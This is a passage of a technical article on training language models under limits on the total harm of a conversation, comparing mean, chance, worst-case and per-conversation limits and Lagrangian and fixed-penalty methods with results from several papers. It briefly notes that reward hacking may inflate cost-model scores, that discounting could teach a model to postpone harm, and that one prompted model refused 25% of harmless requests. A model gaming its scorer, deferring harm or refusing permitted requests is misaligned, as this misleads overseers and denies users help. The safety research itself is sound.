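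| Each reply in every conversation, fixed cap | P(c_t ≤ b) = 1 for every t | up to 10 | 0.02 |
| Each reply in every conversation, varying cap | P(c_t ≤ b_t) = 1 for every t | up to 10 | 0.02 |

The survey counts unsafe states, while the table counts unsafe replies. If the state is the whole history, the developer should count a history as unsafe only when its latest reply is unsafe. Otherwise, a single unsafe reply would count again at every later turn.

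Capping the mean harm at each turn, like capping the mean total, does not distinguish the two policies, because A's bad replies fall evenly across the ten turns. The varying cap in the last row can depend on the conversation so far, so it can equal the remaining budget.

### What a limit on the mean allows

Limits on mean harm are popular partly because they fit ordinary training methods. The mean of a reward minus a penalty is the mean reward minus the mean penalty, so a developer can limit mean harm by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. Recent papers such as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* still use a limit on the mean.

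A limit on the mean does restrict single conversations to some extent, provided that harm scores cannot be negative. A conversation with a total of at least a contributes at least a to the average, and no other conversation contributes less than zero, so

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

By Markov's inequality, if the mean is 0.2, up to 20% of conversations can have a total of 1 or more, and up to 2% can have a total of 10 or more, as exactly 2% do under policy A. A developer who wants at most 1% of conversations to reach a total of 1 can guarantee this by limiting the mean to 0.01. But policy B would then fail because its mean is twenty times the limit, even though none of its conversations comes close to a total of 1.

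The mean also depends on how common each kind of user is. Suppose policy A's bad conversations all come from people who know a trick for getting round its safety training. If the share of these people doubles, the mean total doubles to 0.4 without any change in the model. Whether a model stays within a limit in every conversation depends only on which kinds of user exist, not on how common they are.

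### The chance of any unsafe reply

Let N be the number of unsafe replies in a conversation. If the conversation contains an unsafe reply, N is at least 1, and if not, N is 0. Averaging over conversations gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = P(u_1 = 1) + … + P(u_T = 1).

If a policy's expected number of unsafe replies per conversation is at most 0.05, the chance of any unsafe reply is therefore at most 5%. But a policy that meets the 5% limit can still have an expected number far above 0.05, because a few conversations may contain many unsafe replies. Limiting the expected number is a cautious substitute for limiting the chance, and it rules out some policies that the developer would have accepted.

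Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use this substitute in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, where a simulated vehicle has to stay in a safe region for a whole run. They can estimate the chance of a safe run from samples, but see no straightforward way to optimise a policy for it. The sum of the risks at each step has the same form as a sum of rewards, so standard algorithms can optimise it. If a ten-turn conversation is allowed a 5% chance of containing an unsafe turn, the risks of its turns may add up to 5%, an average of 0.5% per turn.

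Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), also working on robots, show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* how to limit the chance of an unsafe run directly. They give each run one score that depends on whether the robot stayed safe throughout, then use sampled runs to estimate how changing the policy would change the mean score. A developer could do the same with conversations, but each score would show only whether the conversation contained an unsafe reply. If 1% of conversations contain one, about 99 of every 100 samples contain no failure to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this problem for single outputs by sampling bad ones more often during training than the model would normally produce them.

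### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

In September 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) applied a chance limit to language models in *Beyond Average Safety*. Their concern is that fine-tuning a model on a new task can undo its earlier safety training. They keep 5,000 prompts with safe replies and compute the loss on each pair, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the safe reply. Their limit applies to Δ, the rise in this loss over the reference model:

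share of pairs with Δ > 0.1 is at most 5%

A rise of 0.1 means that the model has become about 10% less likely to give that safe reply.

A share is hard to train on because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count for each pair, which is 0 or 1, with the ramp max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), which is never lower. If the ramp averages at most 0.05, the share is at most 5%. With these settings the ramp simplifies to 10Δ when Δ is positive and zero otherwise, so the training condition is that the mean rise, with falls counted as zero, is at most 0.005. Markov's inequality then limits the share to 0.005/0.1, or 5%. This is still a limit on a mean, but falls on some pairs cannot offset rises on others.

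At each training step, the method computes the update for the new task. If that update would break the limit, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The model can still exceed the limit because the method estimates it from small batches of pairs.

For the main test, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They then gave each model 700 harmful prompts and used a classifier to judge the replies. The results below are for Qwen-3.5-4B on two of the three tasks.

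| | Harmful replies after the sentiment task | Sentiment accuracy | Harmful replies after the maths task | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model before the task | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the limit | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The limit kept harm at its earlier level in both cases. The model was almost as accurate on the sentiment task as it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning, but it missed most of the improvement on the maths task. Since the limit restricts only the change from the reference model, it also preserves that model's faults. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 78.6% of the prompts before fine-tuning on the sentiment task and to 77.6% afterwards.

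This limit covers the probabilities of stored safe replies to single prompts. It does not cover replies the model writes itself, which Entesari and Fazlyab leave to future work, or the total harm C of a conversation. To limit C, a developer would have to replace the stored prompt-reply pairs with generated conversations, measure C instead of the rise in loss, and require P(C > d) ≤ δ.

### Discounting hides late harm

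The formulas for totals in the survey by Wachi and colleagues discount later turns. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reply with a harm score of 1 at turn 20 adds 0.9^19, or 0.135, to the total. A conversation that is harmless for nineteen turns and ends with such a reply would stay under a limit of 0.2. Discounting therefore works poorly for conversations that escalate, and it could teach a model to postpone harm instead of avoiding it.

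According to Paternain and colleagues, discounting makes sense when the length of an episode is random. If a conversation continues after each turn with a probability of 0.9, it reaches turn 20 only 13.5% of the time, and the total discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn equals the mean total without discounting. This holds only if the length does not depend on what happens in the conversation. That is doubtful for chatbots, since in the chat logs of people with delusional thinking, some of the most worrying kinds of message were much more frequent in longer conversations. Also, if the training conversations already have realistic lengths, discounting accounts for the chance of ending twice.

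A discounted limit can still guarantee safety up to a turn the developer chooses in advance. Each of the first 20 turns has a weight of at least 0.135. To keep the chance of an unsafe reply in those turns at or below 5%, the developer can limit the discounted sum of the risks to 0.135 × 5%, or 0.68%. For the first 50 turns, the limit would be 0.03%.

### The mean of the worst conversations

A chance limit doesn't account for how far bad conversations exceed d. With d = 1 and δ = 2%, policy A passes, and would still pass if its bad replies scored 1,000 instead of 10. A limit on a percentile can even favour the wrong policy. The 95th percentile of the totals is 0.2 for policy B but 0 for policy A, because 98% of policy A's conversations are harmless. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that percentiles often understate rare risks because they leave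 out more extreme values.

The usual remedy is to limit the mean of the worst conversations, which the literature calls the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the worst share α, it is

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α },

where η is a threshold that training can adjust along with the policy. For the worst 5% of policy A's conversations, the minimum is at η = 0 and equals 0.2/0.05, or 4.0. One can check this directly, since the worst 5% consist of 2% with a total of 10 and 3% with a total of 0. For policy B, the mean of the worst 5% is 0.2, like that of any other 5%. (Some papers write α for the share that they leave out, so that the worst 5% corresponds to α = 0.95.)

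If the mean harm of the worst 5% of conversations is at most d, then the overall mean is at most d, and at most 5% of conversations exceed d. Otherwise the worst 5% would all exceed d, and so would their mean. Setting the fraction α to 1 limits the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero, the limit approaches one that holds in every conversation.

Researchers have mostly used the CVaR in fine-tuning by maximising it rather than setting a limit on it. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to improve the rewards of its worst outputs for one chosen α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make α an input to the model, so that a developer can choose a stricter setting for medical advice than for creative writing without retraining. At values of α not used in training, their model did about as well as models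 trained separately for each value. Both methods score single replies. Liu and colleagues also take the worst replies to each prompt and then average over prompts, so good results on most prompts can make up for bad results on a few. To protect individual users, a developer should instead take the worst share of all conversations pooled together.

### Comparing the whole distribution with a reference model

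A developer can also require the trained model to be at least as safe as the reference model at every level of harm. For every number a, the chance of a total above a must be no higher than it was before:

P(C_π > a) ≤ P(C_ref > a)

This is first-order stochastic dominance. A developer can apply it by ranking conversations by harm, without knowing how much worse one is than another. But in many pairs of policies, neither dominates the other. For example, policy A is more likely than B to exceed a total harm of 1, but B is more likely than A to exceed 0.1. Whether a policy passes also depends on the reference model. If the reference model did harm of 10 in 3% of conversations and none in the rest, policy A would pass and policy B would fail.

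In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply dominance to the costs of single replies in Safe RLHF. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare the two lists rank by rank. They then add up the gaps wherever the trained model's cost is lower and require the sum to be at least κ. They can target the CVaR or other measures of rare harm by giving more weight to the gaps at the highest costs.

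This requirement does not by itself ensure dominance, because gaps in the other direction count as zero. With policy B as the reference, policy A lowers the total by 0.2 in 98% of conversations but does harm of 10 in the other 2%. Since that 2% counts as zero, the average reduction is 0.196, and policy A would pass with κ = 0.19. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs the opposite gaps to be zero, and report that these gaps typically approach zero by the end of training.

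In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 93% of replies as safe after Safe RLHF, 97% with the CVaR weighting and 92% with equal weights. Training had used the same cost model, so reward hacking may have inflated these figures. A separate judge compared the CVaR version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from outside the training data. It rated the CVaR version less harmful in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

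### What stricter limits cost in helpfulness

Suppose the user asks a medical question in 10% of conversations, the most helpful answer has a harm score of 0.5, and every other conversation is harmless. With d = 0.2, the form of the limit determines how many of these users can get that answer.

| Limit | Share of these users who can get the full answer |
|---|---|
| Mean total at most 0.2 | All |
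| At most 5% of conversations above 0.2 | Half |
| Mean of the worst 5% at most 0.2 | One in five |
| Every conversation at most 0.2 | None |

Wachi and colleagues also conclude in their survey that limits with probability one usually make a policy safer but lower its reward. The experiments on language models suggest that emphasizing rare harm has a similar drawback. With the CVaR weighting, the model of Chittepu and colleagues scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF and had a higher mean cost. Three other weightings that emphasized high costs less strongly kept helpfulness about the same and still raised the share of safe replies.

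Liu and colleagues report a trade-off on a task that doesn't involve harm, writing film reviews that a classifier rates as positive. Training the model on the worst 10% of its outputs, rather than the worst 90%, raised its average score on the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered its average on the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The model had only 70 million parameters, and results varied so much between runs that the 0.10 drop on the worst 80% could be due to chance. On safety prompts, training on the worst 10% improved both averages, but that test did not measure helpfulness.

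A limit that must hold in every conversation is also the hardest to enforce. Even for single replies, such a limit requires every possible response to stay under the threshold, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes. A policy can also reach a point where no permitted action is left. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) handles this by assuming an emergency stop. In most conversations, a refusal can serve as that stop if its harm score is zero.

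A limit on every conversation is worth its drawbacks for severe or irreversible harm, such as instructions for a weapon, where no number of harmless conversations makes up for one bad one. For small harms, such as slightly poor advice, a limit on the mean is usually enough, because ten users who each lose a little are about as badly off in total as one who loses ten times as much. A limit on the mean harm of the worst conversations suits harms between these extremes, where the developer can tolerate some failures but not very large ones. If all unsafe replies are about equally bad, it is simpler to limit their expected number. A developer can also combine limits, for example by requiring a mean total harm of at most 0.2 and a total of at most 1 in every conversation. Policy B satisfies both limits, but policy A fails the second.

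## Training with a penalty on the conversation's total: the Lagrangian method

To keep the mean total harm of conversations under a limit d, a developer can subtract λ points of reward for every unit of harm. If λ is too low, the mean total stays above d, and if it is too high, the model refuses requests that the limit would have allowed. The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training, raising it while the mean total exceeds d and lowering it otherwise. Dai and colleagues used this method for single replies in Safe RLHF, and it also works for a conversation's total harm C.

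### From a limit to a price

The problem to solve is

maximise E[r_1 + … + r_T] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C] ≤ d

For a conversation, KL is the expected sum over the turns of log(π(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)). The probabilities of the user's messages cancel because each message depends only on the history and the reply before it, whichever model wrote that reply.

The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

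L(π, λ) = E[r_1 + … + r_T] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the mean total exceeds d, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the mean total is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

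Training reverses the order. It looks for the best policy at a given λ, and then for the λ at which the value of that best policy is lowest:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

The slope of g is d − E[C], where E[C] is the mean total of the best policy for that λ. Moving downhill with step size η gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (E[C] − d))

While λ is fixed, the term λ · d is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. The rest splits into turns:

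L(π, λ) = E[ Σ_t ( r_t − λ · c_t − β · log(π(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)) ) ] + λ · d

A developer can therefore subtract λ · c_t from the reward at each turn and maximise the sum with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike methods with a separate multiplier for each state, this method uses the same λ for every turn of every conversation, so a unit of harm lowers the reward by λ whether the conversation so far contains no harm or is already far over the limit.

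### The training loop

1. Take a set of opening messages typical of real users. Let a user simulator, a second model that plays the user, carry on a conversation from each of them with the current policy.
2. Score every reply for helpfulness and for the harm it adds, given the history. Add up the harm scores of each conversation to get its total C.
3. Compute the adjusted reward of each turn, which is r_t − λ · c_t minus the KL term.
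4. For each reply, add up the adjusted rewards from its own turn to the end of the conversation. Make replies with an above-average sum more probable and the others less probable.
5. Average C over the batch and update λ.
6. Repeat with the new policy and the new λ, until the mean total settles at or below d and the reward stops improving.

The sum in step 4 starts at the reply's own turn because a reply can lead to later harm but cannot change earlier harm. The four replies in the fasting example had harm scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With λ = 2, the penalties are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum for the last reply is its own penalty, 0.6, while the sum for the first is the total of all four, 1.4. If the first reply ended with an offer that led the user on, the model can learn to leave out the offer, even though that reply itself scored only 0.1. If the first reply had no influence on what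 followed, other first replies will on average have the same later penalties, so these cancel when the replies are compared.

For step 5, suppose d = 0.5, η = 0.5 and λ = 2, and four conversations have totals of 0, 0, 0.4 and 2.4. Their mean is 0.7, so λ rises to 2.1. Batches have to be much larger than this when harm is rare. If 2% of a model's conversations have a total of 10 and the rest have 0, the mean total is 0.2, so λ should rise if the limit is 0.1. But 52% of batches of 32 conversations contain no harmful conversation, and λ falls after each of those. Averaging over several recent batches reduces this noise but makes λ react more slowly.

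### An example with three strategies

Suppose a model can conduct a conversation in only three ways. It can decline every risky request, give general information, or answer everything in full. The limit is d = 0.5, and there is no KL penalty yet.

| Strategy | Reward | Total harm | Reward − 2 × harm | Reward − 3 × harm | Reward − 4 × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
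| General information | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Full answers | 7 | 4 | −1 | −5 | −9 |

The best policy within the limit gives general information in half of all conversations and declines in the other half, for a mean total harm of 0.5 and a mean reward of 3.5. It never gives full answers, because moving from declining to general information adds 3 points of reward for one unit of harm, while moving from general information to full answers adds only 2 points for three more units.

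The multiplier for this policy is λ = 3, at which declining and giving general information are equally good. λ is also the rate at which the best mean reward rises as the limit d is loosened, so raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise that reward by 0.3.

With this policy, half of all conversations have a total of 1, twice the allowed amount. The policy still satisfies the limit because the other half do no harm, which brings the average down to 0.5. The limit therefore doesn't keep every conversation within 0.5, and raising λ only changes how many go over.

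At λ = 3, any mix of declining and general information has the same adjusted reward, so the price alone does not lead to equal shares. The KL penalty removes the tie. For a given λ, the best share of each strategy is proportional to

π_ref(strategy) · exp((reward − λ · total)/β)

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives this formula for single replies. In a conversation, the model chooses one reply at a time and does not control the user's messages. The formula then gives the probability of each reply if the exponent also includes the expected value of the rest of the conversation, after subtracting both penalties.

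With β = 1 and a reference model that uses the three strategies equally often, the results are as follows.

| λ | Decline | General information | Full answers | Mean reward | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 4.2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 73% | 27% | 0% | 2.8 | 0.27 |

If training starts at λ = 0, the model gives full answers in 88% of conversations, and the mean total is 3.62. With η = 1, the first update raises λ to 3.12, which brings the mean total down to 0.47. The second update lowers λ to 3.09, and λ then settles at about 3.01.

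### When a suitable price exists

Reversing the order of the two optimisations gives the same answer only if the lowest value of g equals the best value within the limit, a condition called strong duality. It holds in the example without a KL penalty, since g(3) = 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5.

Strong duality follows from two conditions. One is Slater's condition, that some policy has a mean total strictly below d. A model that refuses everything is usually such a policy, because refusals normally score zero. But the condition fails if the developer sets d = 0, because harm scores are never negative. It can also fail if the scorer is flawed. If every refusal scores 0.03, twenty refusals add up to 0.6, so even a model that always refuses would exceed a limit of 0.5.

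Slater's condition also limits how high the price can go. Let V be the reward minus the KL penalty, V* its best value within the limit, and λ* the price that goes with it. No policy has a Lagrangian above V* at that price, so for a safe policy with value V_s and mean total C_s,

V_s + λ* · (d − C_s) ≤ V*, and therefore λ* ≤ (V* − V_s)/(d − C_s)

In the example, declining gives a bound of (3.5 − 2)/0.5 = 3, which is exactly the right value of λ. A developer who doesn't know V* can use the highest possible reward instead, which gives (7 − 2)/0.5 = 10. If λ keeps rising well past this bound, it is already large enough, and the developer should look for an error in the scores or in the training of the policy.

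The other condition is that the problem is concave, which it is if the policy can assign any probabilities to replies. For any two such policies, there is a third that behaves as if it chose one of them by a fair coin toss at the start of each conversation. Its mean reward and mean total are halfway between theirs, and its KL penalty is no greater than their average.

A neural network may not be able to represent that third policy. Suppose the network could learn each of the three strategies but no mix of them. Its best policy within the limit would be to always decline, for a reward of 2, but the lowest value of g would still be 3.5, and no λ would close that gap. A language model picks its words at random and can probably come close to most mixes, so the more serious problem is likely to be finding the best policy. As Li and colleagues note, the objective is no longer concave in the network's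 parameters, and training may miss the best policy for a given λ. Updating λ can still bring the mean total down to d, but with a lower reward than the limit would allow.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

Without a KL penalty, the model in the example keeps switching to whichever strategy has the highest adjusted reward. When λ is just under 3, the model gives general information in every conversation, so the mean total is 1 and λ rises past 3. The model then declines everything, the mean total drops to 0, and λ falls again. With small steps, the mean total averages about 0.5 over training, but no single model has a mean total of 0.5, and the developer deploys only the last one. Keeping several of these models and picking one at random for each conversation would satisfy the limit on the mean, but half the users would get a model that always exceeds that limit.

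The KL penalty makes the policy respond more gradually. From the formula for the shares,

slope of E[C] as λ rises = −Var(C)/β

where Var(C) is the variance of the total between conversations, about 0.25 here at λ = 3. Raising λ by 0.1 lowers the mean total by 0.03 if β = 1 and by 0.23 if β = 0.1. Each update multiplies a small error in λ by 1 − η · Var(C)/β, so λ converges only if η is below 2β/Var(C). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.8. A step size of 0.5 works, but with a step size of 1 the mean total ends up alternating between 0.14 and 0.86. Totals usually vary more in long conversations, so these need smaller steps.

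All this assumes that the policy reaches its optimum before each update of λ, which would take a great deal of compute for a large model. Developers usually train the policy for only a few steps between updates, and Li and colleagues explain why this may not converge either. In the simplest problem of this kind, one side chooses a number x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both sides take a gradient step with step size α at the same time, the distance from (x, y) to the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by only about 0.5% per step, but x and y keep spiralling outward for as long as training lasts.

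Their remedy is an optimistic update, which uses a prediction of the next step. In their experiments, they updated the multiplier λ with 2g_t − g_(t−1) instead of g_t, the latest excess over the limit. If the mean total was 0.5 over the limit at the last update and is 0.3 over now, the update uses 0.1 instead of 0.3, so λ rises more slowly before the mean total reaches the limit.

Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the optimistic method has last-iterate convergence: the final policy approaches the solution, not just the average over training. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every reply a positive probability, and a policy that can be any distribution over replies. For neural networks, they prove only that the policy comes within some distance of the solution.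 This distance depends on the errors in each update, and a policy that far from the solution may be slightly over the limit.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on single prompts with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety threshold and scored better on both helpfulness and safety. These scores came from the same models used in training. The advantage may also be smaller at the step sizes that developers normally use.

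### Learned and fixed multipliers on single replies

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested the method on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers requests combining text and an image. The limits apply to single replies. At most a share ε of replies to harmful requests may give real help, and at most 10% of replies to harmless requests may be refusals. Han calls these shares budgets, but they are rates, so a conversation cannot use them up. Each limit has its own learned multiplier, which rises when the average score in recent batches is above the limit.

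Training took 80 steps on 120 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The harm scores came from Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. A different model then judged the replies to 1,037 new prompts designed to provoke harm. The table shows one training run per setting.

| Setting | Harm score at the end of training | λ for harm at the end | Harmful replies to the new prompts |
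|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 23% | none | 12.2% |
| Limit of 20% | 15% | 0 | 12.0% |
| Limit of 10% | 12% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| Limit of 5% | 9% | 3.78 | 6.5% |
| Fixed λ of 2 | 9% | 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed λ of 1.42 | not reported | 1.42 | 12.0% |

Stricter limits led to less harm, and refusals of harmless requests stayed between 2% and 4% for every limit. Under the 20% limit, λ rose at first and then returned to zero, after which the model trained as if there were no limit. Under the 5% limit, the model still exceeded the limit when training stopped, and λ was still rising.

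A fixed λ of 2 did about as well as the learned λ under the 10% limit. But Han had taken the value 2 from the peak of the learned run, so a developer without that run would have had to search for it. Fixing λ at 1.42, where the learned run ended, did no better than training without a limit. If the learned run had converged, training at its final λ should have produced a similar policy. The difference suggests that 80 steps were too few for it to converge, and that the result depended on the higher λ earlier in training.

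Chance could also explain part of it. Han repeated the runs with no limit and with a 10% limit from three random seeds. The limit lowered harm from 12.2% to 7.6%, from 10.8% to 5.1%, and from 10.0% to 9.8%. The third run had the least harm early in training, so λ rose the least. Harm under the same limit ranged from 5.1% to 9.8%, a wider spread than most of the gaps in the table. The fixed values had only one run each.

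The experiments also exposed two ways a learned multiplier can fail that matter for conversations. One is bias in the scorer. The update compares the limit with the average score, so if the scorer overstates the rate by b on average (b is negative if it understates it), the update pushes the true rate toward ε − b instead of ε. Han replaced Jev with a small open model that overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so a 10% limit became a target of −6% for the true rate. Because a rate can't be negative, the multiplier for refusals kept climbing. It reached 2.8 although the model refused only 2% of harmless requests, and this pressure against refusing largely cancelled the effect of the harm limit. In a conversation of T turns, the scoring errors add up, and the target for the mean total moves from d to d − Tb.

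The other failure comes from the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and training makes each one more or less probable depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. On harmful prompts, Han's reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm score. Two replies with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 get rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 when λ = 0, and 0.2 and −1.4 when λ = 3. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1, so λ has no effect. In Han's runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm.

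If a conversation has separate scores for helpfulness and harm, λ would not cancel completely, because it would still change how much harm counts relative to helpfulness. But dividing would keep the overall training signal from growing with λ. A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division, or by standardising helpfulness and harm separately before multiplying harm by λ.

To correct both problems, Han used 200 labelled replies for each question to fit a rising step function that converts the open model's scores into realistic rates, and standardised the two parts separately. With both corrections, harmful replies averaged 4.8% over three seeds, compared with 7.6% without the score correction and 8.9% for standard GRPO without limits. The model refused an average of 4.0% of 100 new harmless requests, compared with 1.3% for standard GRPO. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful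 requests reduced harmful replies to 5.0%, but it refused 25% of the harmless requests.

### Limits in dialogue

Gao and colleagues used a learned λ to limit the mean cost of conversations with their food-delivery chatbot. The cost was issuing vouchers, and the limit was a voucher rate of 30%. A 32-billion-parameter model played the customers in conversations of up to 15 turns. Their experiment therefore tests the loop on whole conversations, but not the scoring of harm.

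They updated λ with a PID controller, a common device for keeping a machine at a set temperature or speed. With e_k as the excess over the limit at step k,

λ ← λ + K_P · e_k + K_I · (sum of all e so far) + K_D · (e_k − e_(k−1))

kept between 0 and a maximum. The term with K_P is the ordinary update. The term with K_I grows if an excess persists, and the one with K_D slows λ down when the cost is already falling.

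On difficult customers, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot had a voucher rate of 38.8% without a penalty, 34.5% with a simpler update of λ and 30.8% with the PID controller. A fixed λ lowered the rate to 24.6%, but customer satisfaction was 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.74 for the PID version. This is weak evidence about fixed penalties in general, because results are reported for only one fixed λ, and a lower one might have come closer to 30%. Satisfaction without any penalty was 2.60. Ideal training without a penalty would have reached at least 2.74, because the chatbot was free to use the same strategy as the PID version, so differences of this size may come from imperfect training or chance.

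The learned λ brought the voucher rate close to the limit but did not always keep it under. With easier customers, the same chatbot had a rate of 34.6%. A 14-billion-parameter version stayed under the limit with both groups of customers, at 27.5% and 28.7%. Since λ is adjusted using only training conversations, the rate may exceed the limit for users with different requests.

Gao and colleagues charge a voucher only to the turn in which the chatbot issues it, so an earlier reply that raised the customer's hopes of compensation is not charged. This may matter little for vouchers, but a developer who wants to limit harm needs the sum in step 4 of the loop, which includes the charges from later turns.

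*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* deals with harm in conversations that include images. It states a limit, but on the mean safety score per turn, which has to be at least τ. The total could therefore grow with the length of the conversation, and very safe turns could make up for a harmful one. Training then drops the limit and maximises a weighted sum,

Σ_t α_t · (0.1 · helpfulness_t + safety_t)

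The fixed weight of 0.1 on helpfulness has the same effect as a fixed λ of 10 on safety, so the method neither bounds the total nor learns a multiplier.

The weights α_t add up to 1 and focus training on turns where some of the model's attempts are safe and others are not. For each turn, the method takes eight attempts and multiplies the variance of their safety scores by e^(−mean safety). But if all eight are equally harmful, the variance is zero, and the turn gets the same low weight as one where all eight are equally safe. On two models with 7 billion parameters, the method reduced successful attacks by more than 10% and improved harmlessness by at least 8% and helpfulness by at least 13%. These gains show that training on whole conversations can make a model safer, but the method set no limit on a conversation's total harm.

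None of these three experiments bounds the total harm of a text conversation. Han's experiment uses a learned multiplier for harm but covers only single replies. The voucher experiment uses a learned multiplier on whole conversations but does not involve harm. The work with images covers harmful conversations but uses a fixed weight. So the evidence that the Lagrangian method can limit total harm in text dialogue is indirect.

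### A fixed penalty on the excess

In their method, CS-RLHF, Pandit and colleagues avoid learning λ altogether. They keep it fixed and charge only for the part of the mean cost that exceeds the limit. Applied to the total of a conversation, their objective is

maximise E[r_1 + … + r_T] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0)

together with the usual KL penalty. In the three-strategy example without the KL penalty, take λ = 4. Declining has a value of 2, general information has 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3, and an equal mix of the two has 3.5, because its mean total is exactly 0.5 and there is nothing to charge. The mix is the best policy. An ordinary fixed penalty of 4 on all harm would instead make the model decline everything.

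Any λ above 3 gives the same result, so the developer doesn't have to tune it precisely. But a λ below 3 fails. At λ = 2, for example, general information has a value of 4 and beats the mix, although its mean total is twice the limit. The fixed penalty therefore has to be higher than the λ that the Lagrangian method would have learned, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for their objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The published proof works only if rewards are never negative. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the same argument requires λ to be at least 2R_max/ε. Either condition can be far stricter than necessary. With rewards of up to 7 and ε = 0.1, the first requires λ to be at least 70, although anything above 3 is enough in the example. Pandit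 and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment. The theorem applies only to the best policy for the objective, which training may not find, and only to a limit on the mean.

The experiments favour the fixed penalty, but not conclusively. When they used their own classifier to score harm, human reviewers judged 75.3% of replies safe after Lagrangian training and 93.6% after training with the fixed penalty. The share that was both safe and helpful rose from 65.6% to 90.3%. When they used Safe RLHF's cost model instead, the share of safe replies rose only from 64.0% to 70.3%. They trained one model per setting, and Han's runs varied so much between seeds that this smaller gain could be due to chance.

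Pandit and colleagues also compared a λ that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed λ of 30. With the lower values, about half of the replies to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round safety training) were still unsafe. At 30, all replies scored as safe, but many were much less helpful. This comparison does not separate the effect of fixing λ from the effect of making it several times larger. All these tests use single prompts, and the researchers leave multi-turn prompts to future work.

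A developer could also penalize each conversation's excess separately, by replacing max(E[C] − d, 0) with E[max(C − d, 0)]. Harmless conversations would then no longer offset harmful ones. In the three-strategy example, general information exceeds the limit by 0.5 every time the model gives it. Once λ is above 6, it is worth less than declining, and the best policy keeps every conversation within the limit.

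The penalty per unit of harm has to vary from turn to turn. In the fasting example, with a limit of 0.5, the running totals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The first three replies receive no penalty, and the fourth receives a penalty of λ × 0.2, for the part of its harm that goes over the limit. To predict the penalty for its next reply, the model needs information about how much of the limit the earlier replies have used.

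## Training with the remaining budget as part of the state

To keep every conversation within the harm limit d, a developer can require that each reply's harm not exceed the remaining budget z_t. If the model receives z_t before writing each reply, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it to follow this rule, with no multiplier λ to adjust.

### From the total to a rule for each turn

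For harm scores that are zero or more,

c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T ≤ d exactly when c_t ≤ z_t for every turn t from 1 to T

Since z_t = d − (c_1 + … + c_(t−1)), the condition c_t ≤ z_t is the same as c_1 + … + c_t ≤ d, which means that the running total, including the current reply, is within the limit. If this holds at every turn, it holds at the last one, where the running total is the total of the whole conversation. Conversely, if the whole total is at most d, every running total is too, because the later scores cannot be negative.

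Only the second half of the proof needs non-negative scores. If scores could be negative, the rule would still keep the total within d, but it would forbid some conversations whose final total is within d.

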